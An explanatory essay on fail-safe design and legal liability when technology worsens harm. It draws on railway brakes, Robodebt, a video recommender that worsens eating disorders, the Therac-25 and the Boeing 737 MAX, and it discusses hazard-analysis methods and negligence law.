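# Designing technology to fail safely, and liability when it makes harm worse

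## What failing safely means and how negligence works

A fail-safe device is designed so that a failure leads to a state that does little or no harm, which engineers call the safe state. A train's safe state is standing still with the brakes on, and a railway signal's is showing "danger". Tort law covers civil wrongs, other than breaches of contract, for which a court can order compensation, and much of it depends on whether somebody was careless. Fail-safe design becomes relevant to tort law when an injured person argues that a technology's maker (whoever designs, builds or supplies it) or its operator (whoever deploys it) should have arranged for it to fail differently. It is also relevant, though harder to apply, when an old problem such as bullying or addiction got worse while the technology worked as intended.

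### The automatic air brake

The railway air brake is the usual example of fail-safe design, though its simplest form, the straight air brake, does not fail safely. A compressor on the locomotive fills a tank with air. When the driver opens a valve, the air runs down a pipe to a cylinder under each car and pushes a piston, which presses the brake shoes against the wheels. Because the brakes need pressure in the pipe to work, a burst hose leaves the train with no air brakes.

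The American inventor George Westinghouse reversed this arrangement around 1870. In his automatic brake, every car carries its own reservoir of compressed air and a control device called the triple valve. While the train runs, the locomotive keeps the pipe at high pressure, which fills the reservoirs and keeps the brakes off. When the pipe pressure falls below the pressure in a car's reservoir, the triple valve lets air from the reservoir into the brake cylinder, which applies the brakes. When the pipe pressure rises again, the valve empties the cylinder and refills the reservoir. The driver therefore brakes by letting air out of the pipe. Hoses can still burst and couplings can still part, but either failure also lets air out and brings the entire train to a halt, according to *#273 Westinghouse Automatic Air Brake*, a landmark notice from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers.

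In June 1889 an excursion train carrying about 940 people stalled on a steep climb near Armagh, in Ireland. Its brakes ran the length of the train but were of the older, non-automatic kind. The engine applied them by creating a vacuum in a pipe, and letting air in released them. The crew decided to take the front of the train ahead and come back for the rest. Uncoupling the rear ten vehicles released their brakes, leaving only a hand brake and some stones under the wheels to hold them. The front portion rolled back slightly as it started and jolted the rear portion, which ran a mile and a half downhill into the next train. Eighty people died. The government inspector concluded that an automatic brake would in all probability have prevented the disaster, because dividing the train would have put the brakes on. Within three months Parliament passed an act letting the Board of Trade order railways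 to fit passenger trains with brakes that apply automatically when the connection fails. The US Congress made air brakes mandatory in 1893, starting in 1900.

Almost eighty years after Armagh, Peacock (1968) remarked in *Fail-safe provisions in braking and application to A.P.T*, written for British Rail's research arm, that nobody had yet precisely defined the "fail-safe" quality of railway brakes.

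A later accident shows why a definition matters. On the night of 5 July 2013, a locomotive engineer parked a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. He set seven hand brakes and the locomotives' own air brakes, which need pressure to stay on, and released the automatic brakes on the rest of the train. He left one engine running to keep the pressure up, but it caught fire, firefighters shut it down, and nobody started another. Air leaked out at about one pound per square inch per minute. A sudden loss of air would have applied the automatic brakes, but the Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that this leak was too slow to do so. The locomotive brakes weakened as the pressure fell, and the hand brakes could not hold the train alone. The train rolled about seven miles, derailed near the centre of the town and burned, killing 47 people.

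### Fail-safe and the terms around it

*Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991), a glossary from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), supplies the precision that Peacock missed. It defines a system as fail-safe only "with respect to" a given failure, and only if that failure leads directly to a safe condition. A design that becomes safe only because a backup starts up does not qualify. According to the glossary, the concept has no meaning unless someone names the kind of failure and the situation. By this test, the automatic air brake is fail-safe with respect to a burst hose but not a slow leak.

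According to an appendix to the glossary, a safety device moving from its normal state to its safe one needs a signal to start the change, a force to carry it out, and some means of continuing to operate afterwards. In Westinghouse's brake, the drop in pressure is the signal and the air in each car's reservoir is the force, but at Lac-Mégantic the signal was too weak to apply the brakes.

Inherent safety is a stronger property than failing safely. A design is inherently safe against a hazard if the hazard is absent. For example, a plant that contains nothing combustible cannot burn, whatever else goes wrong. A fail-safe device leaves the hazard in place and controls what follows a failure, but that control could fail too. The IAEA drafters thought it seemed impossible to remove every inherent hazard from a reactor of practical size, and advised against describing any whole plant as "inherently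 safe". Fault tolerance describes how many faults or human errors a system can absorb, and the drafters allowed the term only for comparing one design with another.

Some systems cannot stop safely, such as an aircraft a few metres above the runway. Engineers therefore make its automatic landing system fail-operational, meaning it keeps working after a failure. Uruguay's civil aviation authority, DINACIA, applies the term to a system whose remaining parts can complete the approach, flare and landing. This requires duplicate equipment, and after one failure there may be no duplicate left. Under the rules of EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, a system that is no longer fail-operational after a first failure must behave as fail-passive. A further fault may then end the automatic landing, but it must not throw the aircraft off its path, and the pilot takes over.

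In software and security, the usual choice is between failing closed and failing open. When something goes wrong, a fail-closed system blocks the action and a fail-open system lets it through. Neither is always safe. An electric lock that fails closed protects a vault during a power cut but can trap people in a burning office. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, had to make this choice across its products after an outage in November 2025 that began with the failed rollout of a machine-learning classifier for detecting bots. Its systems now fall back on the last configuration known to work, where one exists. Otherwise, its engineers decide case by case whether reduced service is better than none. For instance, if a configuration file is corrupt, Cloudflare planned to let visitors through without scoring them as likely humans or bots, which would keep the websites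 up but let some bots in.

### Negligence

After Armagh, an inquest jury found six railway employees culpably negligent, including the driver and the clerk who had ordered the crew to divide the train. The findings led to criminal charges, but no convictions. Reports of the inquest mention no finding against the company's senior management, although the company had been running passenger trains with brakes that came off when a train parted. An injured passenger today would more probably sue in a civil court, and could argue that the company should have fitted the better brake. The claim would be in negligence, the tort of causing someone harm by failing to take the reasonable care one owes them.

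An everyday case shows the parts. A driver reads a text message at the wheel and hits a woman on a pedestrian crossing, breaking her leg. To win compensation she must prove four things, which the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a briefing for members of the US Congress, lists with a distracted motorist of its own:

- **Duty.** The driver owed her a duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harming particular people. Motorists owe it to pedestrians and to other drivers.
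- **Breach.** Reading the message fell short of that care.
- **Damage.** She suffered an injury that courts recognise.
- **Cause.** The breach brought the injury about.

She has to show that her claim is more likely true than not. On breach, the legal scholar Bryan Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, stresses that the standard is objective. A newly licensed teenager has to drive as carefully as a professional, and a company cannot excuse itself by pointing to common practice if its whole industry takes too few precautions. (One way to decide how much precaution is enough, the Hand formula, weighs its cost against the harm it would prevent.)

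A negligence claim requires actual damage. If a driver runs a red light and hits nobody, the police may write a ticket, but no one has a negligence claim. Courts readily compensate physical injury and property damage. They have often refused claims for emotional distress without physical injury, though Choi notes that they have relaxed somewhat, and most dismiss claims for purely financial loss. These limits benefit makers of technologies that mainly affect mood, sleep or reputation.

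To prove cause, the woman must pass two tests. Under the "but for" test, she must show that she would have escaped injury if the driver had been paying attention. If she had stepped out from behind a van so late that any driver would have hit her, the phone made no difference and her claim fails. The second test, proximate cause, excludes consequences that are too remote or that nobody could have foreseen. Suppose the collision delays a bus, and a passenger misses his flight, takes a later one and dies when it crashes. Although he would be alive but for the text message, no court is likely to make the driver pay for his death.

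Judges worked out most of these rules case by case, and in the United States the rules are largely a matter of state law. They therefore vary from court to court. A minority of US courts, for example, allow some claims for purely financial loss. According to the University of British Columbia's wiki, Canadian courts have described negligence as having anywhere from two to five elements, and some scholars count the two tests of cause separately. In much of continental Europe, courts start from a civil code rather than past cases. Judges can extend judge-made law to a new technology without waiting for a statute. As Lord Macmillan put it in *Donoghue v. Stevenson*, the British case behind much of the modern law, "the categories of negligence are never closed". Legislatures can still rule out some claims by statute. In the United States, the best-known example for online services is Section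 230, which bars courts from treating a service as the publisher of what others post.

### Strict liability and design defects

Strict liability means liability for harm without proof of carelessness. It applies mainly to sellers of defective products. The injured person must show that a commercial seller sold the product in a defective condition and that the defect caused the injury. According to the Congressional Research Service, one reason courts have given for this rule is that a business can usually bear the loss, or insure against it, more easily than a customer can.

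A defect may affect a single unit, as when a factory fits one car with a cracked brake hose. A design defect is a danger in the design itself, so every unit made to that design has it. A brake that releases whenever a hose bursts arguably has a design defect, even if every hose is made correctly.

In principle, courts examine people's conduct in negligence cases and the product itself in product liability cases. In practice, the two have become more alike. To decide whether a design is defective, courts commonly consider whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer one, and Choi thinks reasonableness now governs most of product liability law. He also doubts that product liability fits AI services well, since teams of people keep managing and changing them after release, and it is unsettled whether they are "products" at all.

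### When nothing has malfunctioned

Choi observes that when a driverless car runs into a highway barrier, there will be little doubt that the automated driving caused the crash. The failure happened at a definite moment, and without it the car would have reached its destination.

Amplified harm is harm that existed before a technology and that the technology makes more frequent, severe or widespread. Eating disorders, for example, are much older than video apps, but an app that recommends whatever each user is likely to keep watching can make them worse. A girl who has begun to starve herself watches clips about dieting, the app recommends more, and her illness gets worse as she watches them. The app has no bug, and its predictions about her are accurate.

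In ordinary speech, an app that makes a child ill can fairly be said to have malfunctioned, since its maker never wanted that. But an engineer needs a malfunction that the system can detect, a departure from its specification, and here there is none, because the servers are up and the software is doing what its designers built it to do. The app therefore lacks the signal, one of the three things a safety device needs, and without it a safe state would be of no use even if the designers had built one. It is also unclear what that state should be, since switching off the app would not end a girl's eating disorder the way stopping a train ends the danger to anyone in its path. To get a signal, the designers would have to treat the worsening of the illness as the failure and find a way to measure it. Even then, the change might be too gradual to cross any threshold, as it was at Lac-Mégantic.

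Courts face a different difficulty because other causes were already at work. Suppose that among 1,000 girls of a certain age, 100 would develop an eating disorder without the app and 130 do with it. The app is then responsible for 30 additional illnesses. But if nothing distinguishes those 30 girls from the other 100, the chance that the app made the difference for any one of the 130 is 30 in 130, or about 23 percent. The "but for" test requires more than 50 percent, so each of them could lose her case, although the app harmed 30 of them. Real cases are seldom this simple, because a girl's history may show what changed and when, and a court may compensate her for the worsening of an illness she already had.

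Duty can also be harder to establish. Much of the harm that technology amplifies is done by another person, such as a classmate who uses a messaging service to bully, and courts generally do not hold anyone responsible for failing to stop what someone else does. Choi lists exceptions, including one for a defendant who actively increased the danger.

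## Finding how a technology can make an existing harm worse

A video app can recommend dieting clips to a girl with an eating disorder even when none of its parts is broken. Whether its maker would notice this danger before release depends on how the maker looks for it. Engineers call this search hazard analysis. With some methods, they start from the parts of a system and examine how each could fail, while with others they start from the harm and work backwards to its possible causes.

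### Starting from failures

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system. Engineers have applied it to the space shuttle and to American nuclear plants. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) set out the steps in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*. A team lists everything the system has to do and asks how each function could fail. It then scores each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe the effect would be, how likely it is, and how hard it would be to detect. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

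For a burst hose on a train with the straight air brake, a team might give 10 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 6 for detection, for a product of 180. If Westinghouse's automatic brake lowers the severity to 3, the product falls to 54.

Multiplying the scores is questionable because they are only rankings, as Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) point out in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*. An 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of three scores has no clear meaning. For example, a minor failure that happens often (severity 3, occurrence 8, detection 8) and a grave one that happens rarely (severity 8, occurrence 3, detection 8) both get 192. One more point of severity adds 64 to the minor failure's number but only 24 to the grave one's. Partly for such reasons, some engineers now sort failures by a category called action priority. Barsalou (2022)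 compares it with the older number in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*.

Calculating risk more accurately doesn't help with a failure that nobody listed. Shebl and colleagues had two teams in English hospitals analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, and compared the results with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. Nine incidents were of kinds that the teams had missed. The sample is small, but seven of those nine were omitted doses, which are not an obscure failure and were the most common problem in the reports.

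An FMEA of the video app goes wrong when the team asks how a function could fail. The app's function is to pick clips that the user will watch, so it fails if it picks dull clips or none. When it picks dieting clips for a girl who watches them to the end, it has succeeded, so the team never scores those clips. Thomas (2024) makes the general point in *STPA Introduction* that breaking a system down into its functions does not help to identify functions that are unsafe as designed. A team could add "makes an illness worse" to its list of failures, and some researchers have proposed "social failure modes" of this sort, but the team would have to think of the harm first, and FMEA gives little help with that.

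### Starting from the harm

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on the view that accidents result from inadequate control over a whole system, including its users and managers, and can happen even when every part works. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a car rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars on board, and the ferry service came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived to clear the decks.

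The method has four steps, which the video app can illustrate:

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent, and the hazards, meaning conditions of the whole system that would lead to a loss in bad enough circumstances. One loss is that a user's eating disorder gets worse. The hazard is that the app keeps showing dieting clips to someone who is starving herself.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The recommender chooses clips, and what comes back is viewing time. Managers set the recommender's target and see total viewing time. Nobody in the diagram receives any information about health.
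3. They take each command and ask when it would be unsafe. It may be missing when someone needs it, harmful when given, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or kept up for too long or too short a time. One dieting clip may do no harm, but three weeks of them might.
4. They work out why an unsafe command could occur. Here, viewing time rises as the girl gets more ill, and the recommender counts the rise as success.

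As the last step shows, the app gets no signal that anything is wrong because its only feedback improves as the harm grows. The designers can then write a requirement, for instance that the app must detect long runs of dieting clips. Defining the app's safe state includes deciding what it should do when it detects one.

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison made, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. Because Leveson invented STPA, comparisons by outsiders would be more persuasive. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. They concluded that both FMEA and STPA could give that work a useful structure, but that the industry's pace would make either hard to adopt.

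The car industry's standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, under the name "safety of the intended functionality". For example, an emergency braking system might mistake a shadow for a pedestrian and stop the car on a motorway, even though every component works. Under the standard, engineers look for conditions that trigger such behaviour, including reasonably foreseeable misuse. They then change the design or restrict its use, test it in situations they know to be dangerous, and search for dangerous situations they have not thought of. This approach fits the video app better than FMEA does, but it was written for road vehicles. It also typically deals with a function that falls short of what the designers wanted, whereas the app's designers wanted the girl to keep watching.

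STPA is therefore the most likely of these methods to find amplified harm, because the analysts start from the harm and include the people around the machine. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) uses STPA's opening steps to study real incidents, starting with who was affected in each. The method still depends on someone naming the right losses, and analysts will miss the eating disorder if the company lists only lost revenue and server downtime.

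### How harm grows

Knowing how technology makes old problems worse makes it easier to write a list of losses. In *Our Responsibility As Engineers*, the engineer Yonatan Zunger advises teams to ask what someone might want to do with a product and who might suffer from it, as well as what might break. He gives the cautionary example of Google+, a social network launched in 2011. Google made every user's gender public because many languages need it to form sentences such as "X shared a picture with you". People immediately began searching the profiles for women to harass. A product manager had raised the problem a few weeks before the launch, but the team did not make it a priority.

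Harassment was not new in 2011, but the public gender field made targets cheaper to find. A technology can amplify harm by several routes, and often by more than one at once:

- The harmful act costs less. Faking a nude photograph of a classmate once took skill and patience, and with an image generator it takes neither.
- It reaches more people. A rumour that would have stayed in one class can spread to every school in town.
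- It happens faster, so the damage is done before anyone can correct a mistake.
- Some friction disappears. A betting shop closes at night and a gambler has to travel to it, but a betting app is always open and always in his pocket.
- The technology singles out vulnerable people. Software that sends offers to the customers most likely to respond will tend to find the ones who cannot stop.

The computer scientist Kentaro Toyama, who co-founded Microsoft's research laboratory in India, argued more generally in *Geek Heresy* (2015) that technology amplifies the intent and capacity people already have. Computers helped schools that already had capable teachers and committed heads, but did little for badly run ones. On this view, a device cannot make up for missing capacity, and it makes bad intentions more effective. The thesis is useful to a maker because it directs attention to what people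 are already trying to do. It fits less well where a product changes what people want, as a feed of dieting clips might for a girl who began with only a passing interest.

### Setting the baseline

To measure amplified harm, an analyst has to estimate how much harm would have occurred without the technology, because nobody can observe it. The earlier example assumed this figure was 100 girls in 1,000.

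An analyst can compare the same population before and after the technology arrived, but other things change in the meantime, including how much of the harm people notice. The researcher danah boyd has argued that social media makes teenagers' troubles more visible to adults, which could raise the recorded number without any new harm. An analyst can also compare users with non-users, but the two groups may have differed from the start. *Techno-legal Solutionism* (Angel and boyd, 2024) cites studies in which children who had suffered physical or sexual abuse offline were the most at risk online. If such children also use a service more, an analyst who simply compares users with non-users will attribute to the service harm that began offline. But the service may also harm these children most, so the analyst cannot simply leave them out.

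The analyst must also decide what "without the technology" means. If one app vanished, the girl might open a rival one. And if the complaint is that the maker should have built the recommender differently, the right comparison is with the same app and a safer recommender, rather than with a world that has no apps. (How a court can use such estimates to decide one person's claim is a problem of its own.)

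VioGén is a Spanish system that helps police assess the risk of further domestic violence. Officers ask 35 yes-or-no questions, and a model turns the answers into one of five risk levels. Zunger reports that officers accept its rating at least 95 percent of the time, and that in 98 killings examined in detail, the system had rated 56 percent of the victims at "negligible" or "low" risk. That figure does not by itself show that VioGén made the harm worse, because officers working without it would also have misjudged some of those women, and Zunger allows that it may be reducing deaths overall. One effect is easier to attribute to VioGén, which is that a low rating became evidence in court against granting a restraining order, an obstacle that did not exist before there were ratings.

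### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government ran an automated scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. Mistaken demands for repayment were already a problem before the scheme began. Officials had previously followed up about 20,000 discrepancies a year, but by late 2016 the system was sending about 20,000 letters a week.

Benefits depended on what a person had earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave annual totals. The scheme divided the total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. This gives the right answer for someone with steady pay, but many people on benefits have irregular work, which is often why they need them.

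A simplified example shows the error. Suppose an allowance pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman has no work for 13 fortnights and correctly claims A$6,500. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. On that income she would have been entitled to only A$50 a fortnight, or A$650 for the 13 fortnights she claimed. Averaging therefore produces a debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

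Before Robodebt, a compliance officer could ask a welfare recipient's employer for pay records before raising a debt. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the discrepancy themselves through an online portal, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they did not reply, the government could use the averaged income figure to calculate the debt. According to the Federal Court, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

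A hazard analysis could have found this before launch. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare. They worked with eight people from the municipality, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups. In one of their scenarios, the tool gives wrong advice because a government record is out of date, and the caseworker accepts it because the software is supposed to just apply the law. The applicant complains, but staff handle complaints one at a time, so nobody sees a pattern. The scenario is hypothetical, and the researchers found no evidence that the city had violated anyone's rights. They did find that the city kept no error figures and, in its own assessment, described error as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

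For Robodebt, the command to examine would be "demand and collect repayment". The four kinds of unsafe command might then look like this:

| How the command is unsafe | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | A real overpayment goes uncollected |
| Harmful when given | Someone with irregular earnings gets a bill for money she does not owe |
| Wrong time or order | The bill goes out before anyone has checked her pay records |
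| Kept up too long | Collection continues while she disputes the debt |

An FMEA team would more likely have asked whether the data matching could fail or letters could get lost. Those are real problems, but the division by 26 always worked as designed.

The analysis would also have exposed poor feedback. Silence from a recipient could mean that she had moved house or was too ill to reply, but the scheme could treat it as a reason to raise the debt. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and it kept averaging other recipients' income. Qian (2025), in *Challenging a 'Hurt First, Fix Later' Algorithmic System*, adds that the scheme's developers followed a "waterfall" method, completing each phase before starting the next, with little scope to go back.

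Lawyers in the social services department identified this hazard at the time, advising in 2014 that the averaging plan did not comply with the law. A better analysis might have brought that warning to more people, but it could not have made ministers and senior officials act on it. In 2023, a Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The findings Qian cites include a design based on a narrow sample of data, many operational errors, and lasting distress and anxiety among people wrongly accused.

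The government conceded in a court case in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful. In 2020 it settled a class action by agreeing to refund what it had collected, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million more. The claimants' lawyers later reopened the matter with a claim of misfeasance in public office, a tort concerning the knowing abuse of official power. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$548.5 million, subject to court approval.

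### A duty of care for automated decisions

The class action included a negligence claim, but no court ruled on it because of the settlements. Justice Murphy, who approved the first settlement, said the government had completely failed in its obligations, but he doubted the claimants could establish a duty of care because the claim was novel and untested.

Qian argues that courts should recognise a duty of care, and relies on two English cases from the 1970s. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht*, three officers went to bed instead of supervising a group of young offenders, who escaped and damaged a yacht. Giving young offenders more freedom was a policy decision, which the courts would leave to the government, but supervising them was an operational task that officers had to do with care. By analogy, a government may choose to automate its checks for overpayment, but must take care in how it processes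 each person's information. In *Dutton v Bognor Regis*, a council inspector had carelessly approved building work on a house. Lord Denning held that because the council controlled building work, it had a duty to use that control properly. Qian extends this duty to the design of automated systems, since a welfare agency has nearly complete control over the system and the recipient has almost none. A design mistake can also affect millions of people at once, whereas a manual scheme can reach only as many people as its staff can handle.

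The precedents are weak, as Qian acknowledges. English courts have relied less on the distinction between policy and operation since the late 1980s, and Australian courts have been at least as cautious, partly because they feared too many claims. The House of Lords also overruled *Dutton* on whether a claimant can recover purely financial loss. Qian treats that as separate from Lord Denning's reasoning about control, but it is a serious obstacle for Robodebt claims. Most victims lost money or suffered distress without physical injury, and recovery in negligence is most limited for those kinds of harm. A court could accept that the agency owed recipients some duty of care and still refuse most of their claims.

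### Can designers be responsible for social problems?

Angel and boyd, whose paper appeared at a computer science and law symposium in March 2024, object to the broader design duty in the Kids Online Safety Act, a US bill first introduced in 2022. The December 2023 version would have required platforms to take "reasonable measures" in design and operation to prevent and mitigate harms to minors, including depression, eating disorders and bullying. Angel and boyd call the thinking behind the bill techno-legal solutionism, in which legislators assume that engineers could remove a social problem if the law forced them to try.

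They argue that no designer can make classmates include a lonely child or stop news of a disaster from causing anxiety. Schools are also supposed to prevent bullying, and it remains endemic there. They compare the duty to making car manufacturers guarantee that drivers are never distracted, instead of requiring the manufacturers to fit seat belts. They expect companies to respond by making a show of safety and by removing material about gender and sexuality for fear of politically motivated prosecutors. The search for a technical fix would also draw attention away from measures with better evidence behind them, such as access to mental health care.

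The car comparison overstates what the bill required, since "reasonable measures" are not a guarantee. A duty can also be limited to the harm a design adds. The maker of the video app would have to take reasonable care that its recommendations did not make eating disorders worse, but it would not have to prevent the disorders themselves. Angel and boyd are closer to this position than their title suggests. They accept rules about particular features, such as limits on autoplaying videos, and want legislators to consider what a "digital seatbelt" might be. In a passage quoted in Techdirt's *The Social Media Moral Panic Is All About Confusing Risks & Harms*, boyd distinguishes harm from risk, which regulation can reduce but not eliminate. A duty of reasonable care would only require companies to take reasonable steps to reduce risk.

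Rules about particular features are easier to follow than a general duty, but they too have critics. *Nerd Harder* (2025), the UNC Center for Media Law and Policy's analysis of recent state laws on children's online safety, describes a "checklist fallacy", the mistake of reducing safety to a set of technical features. A maker could turn off autoplay, meet every other requirement and still run a recommender that worsens a user's illness.

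A duty limited to added harm avoids that problem, but only where someone can establish how much harm would have occurred without the technology. This was fairly simple with Robodebt, because anyone with the woman's payslips could recalculate her debt and see what the averaging had added. With a social media app, no document shows how ill a girl would have become without it. Angel and boyd note that a National Academies review in 2023 linked social media use to both good and bad outcomes and rejected strong causal claims. The narrower duty would therefore be easier to enforce against an automated decision than against a social media feed.

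## Choosing a safe state and building it in

Suppose the designers of the video app have recognised long runs of dieting clips as a hazard, and the app can detect them. The designers still have to decide what the app should do next. Railway engineers have an easier decision, because a stopped train with its brakes on is safe almost anywhere. Most other systems have several possible safe states, each safe only under certain conditions.

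### Five kinds of safe state

- Stopping is safe if nobody relies on the system from one moment to the next. It suits a circular saw but not a hospital ventilator. The answer can also differ between two functions of one system. A welfare agency that doubts its own figures can safely stop demanding repayments, but it can't safely stop paying benefits.
- Slowing down is safe if the harm depends on speed, or if somebody will use the extra time. A train that passes a faulty signal at walking pace can stop short of anything on the track.
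- Reverting to an earlier version is safe if that version was harmless and still suits its surroundings. Cloudflare does this when it falls back on the last configuration known to work. An old version of a program may lack a security fix, however.
- Reducing functions is safe if the remaining ones don't depend on the faulty part. Some cars with an engine fault limit their own speed, which lets the driver reach a garage.
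- Handing over to a person is safe if that person is paying attention and has the time, information and means to act.

Stopping the video app altogether would be a crude response, and the girl could open a rival app. A delay between clips would leave her watching the same material more slowly. An earlier version of the recommender would probably find the same clips if it was also designed to maximize viewing time. Handing over to a human reviewer would mean giving a stranger information about her health. (A chatbot that refers a suicidal user to a helpline is also handing over.) The most promising choice is to reduce the app's functions, so that it stops recommending dieting clips after a long run of them but otherwise works normally. Some athletes and people on diets prescribed by a doctor would then have to search for the clips themselves.

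### Door locks and defaults

The safe state for an electric door lock depends on the hazard. A lock that needs power to stay locked fails open, so people can escape from a fire but a burglar can get in by cutting the power. A lock that needs power to unlock fails closed, which keeps the burglar out but can trap people in a fire.

A designer can often avoid this choice by treating entry and exit separately. The door stays locked from the outside, while a mechanical bar on the inside opens it without electricity. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* uses such a door, a shop's emergency exit, to illustrate "fail-safe defaults", one of eight principles for designing secure computer systems.

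In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder explained the principle of fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. The alternative is to allow access unless a rule forbids it. The two designs behave identically until somebody makes a mistake. Suppose 40 of a hospital's 500 employees need to see patient records. If an administrator lists those 40 and forgets a doctor, the doctor will complain and the administrator will add her. If the administrator instead lists the 460 who may not see the records and forgets one, that person gains access and perhaps nobody notices.

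Refusing access by default can also cause harm, since a doctor left out of the access rules may need a record urgently. Many hospitals therefore let staff override a refusal in an emergency and log each override for later review.

### Interlocks and redundancy

An interlock is a device that prevents an action unless some condition holds. In a microwave oven, for example, a switch in the door cuts the power when the door opens. Because a switch can fail, a designer may add a second one, a practice engineers call redundancy.

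How much the second safeguard helps depends on whether the two fail independently. Suppose each fails once in 1,000 demands, a demand being an occasion when it has to work. If the failures are independent, both fail together with probability

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

But both safeguards may depend on the same power supply, or the same technician may have fitted both of them wrongly. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both, the shared causes alone contribute

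1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000.

Separate failures that happen to coincide add less than one in a million. The pair therefore fails about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as first calculated. A machine with 10,000 demands a year would have about one dangerous failure a year instead of one a century.

A third copy would hardly help if the shared cause disabled it too. Safeguards of different kinds, such as a software check and a mechanical switch, are usually better because fewer causes will disable both.

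Redundancy can also produce more false alarms. If either of two sensors can stop a machine, and each wrongly does so on one day in 100, the machine will stop needlessly on about two days in 100. Designers can instead fit three sensors and stop the machine when any two signal danger. If the sensors are independent, needless stops fall to about three days in 10,000, and the machine misses a real danger only about three times in a million. Needless stops are a safety problem as well as an inconvenience, because people learn to ignore them.

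### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven. In six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and government records.

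The machine had two modes. In electron mode, magnets spread a relatively weak beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, a beam about 100 times stronger hit a metal target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened them out, absorbing much of their energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. If the strong beam came on while the filter was out of place, the patient could receive an enormous dose.

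The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against such errors. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25, and relied more on software. The Therac-20's software turned out to have related faults, which nobody had noticed because the interlocks had prevented any injuries. AECL's safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. The analysts put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the figure.

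In July 1985 a woman came to a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, for her 24th treatment. The machine stopped after five seconds and displayed an error message and the words "no dose". It had entered a "treatment pause", which the operator could end by pressing one key. The operator tried four more times, with the same result, before the machine suspended treatment completely. An AECL technician later estimated that the woman had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads. A typical single dose is about 200 rads.

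Operators routinely pressed the key because the machines stopped so often. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that her instructors had mentioned so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. The pause was a poor safe state because it was too easy to leave and gave the operator no useful information about the danger.

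A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent device to check the turntable's position. Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to install one, and to make dose-rate faults suspend treatment instead of pausing it. AECL changed the position switches, which it suspected of causing the accident, and claimed that this made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. It cut the permitted restarts from five to three, but did not install the independent device at that stage. Four more overdoses followed. AECL's design changes after a 1987 recall included hardware safeguards against software errors.

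### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added flight control software called MCAS to its 737 MAX to counter the aircraft's tendency to pitch up. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft meeting the oncoming air at too steep an angle. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* reports that in both crashes, false data from a single sensor led MCAS to force the nose down repeatedly until the pilots could no longer recover.

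The aircraft carried two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Roll Call (2020) reports that the committee's staff found the chief project engineer had approved the design without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. According to KSL's *US House report*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later required MCAS to take data from both sensors before the aircraft could return to service. Software can compare the two readings and keep MCAS from moving the nose when they disagree, even though the comparison cannot identify which sensor is wrong. Doing nothing is an acceptable safe state for MCAS because pilots can fly the aircraft without it.

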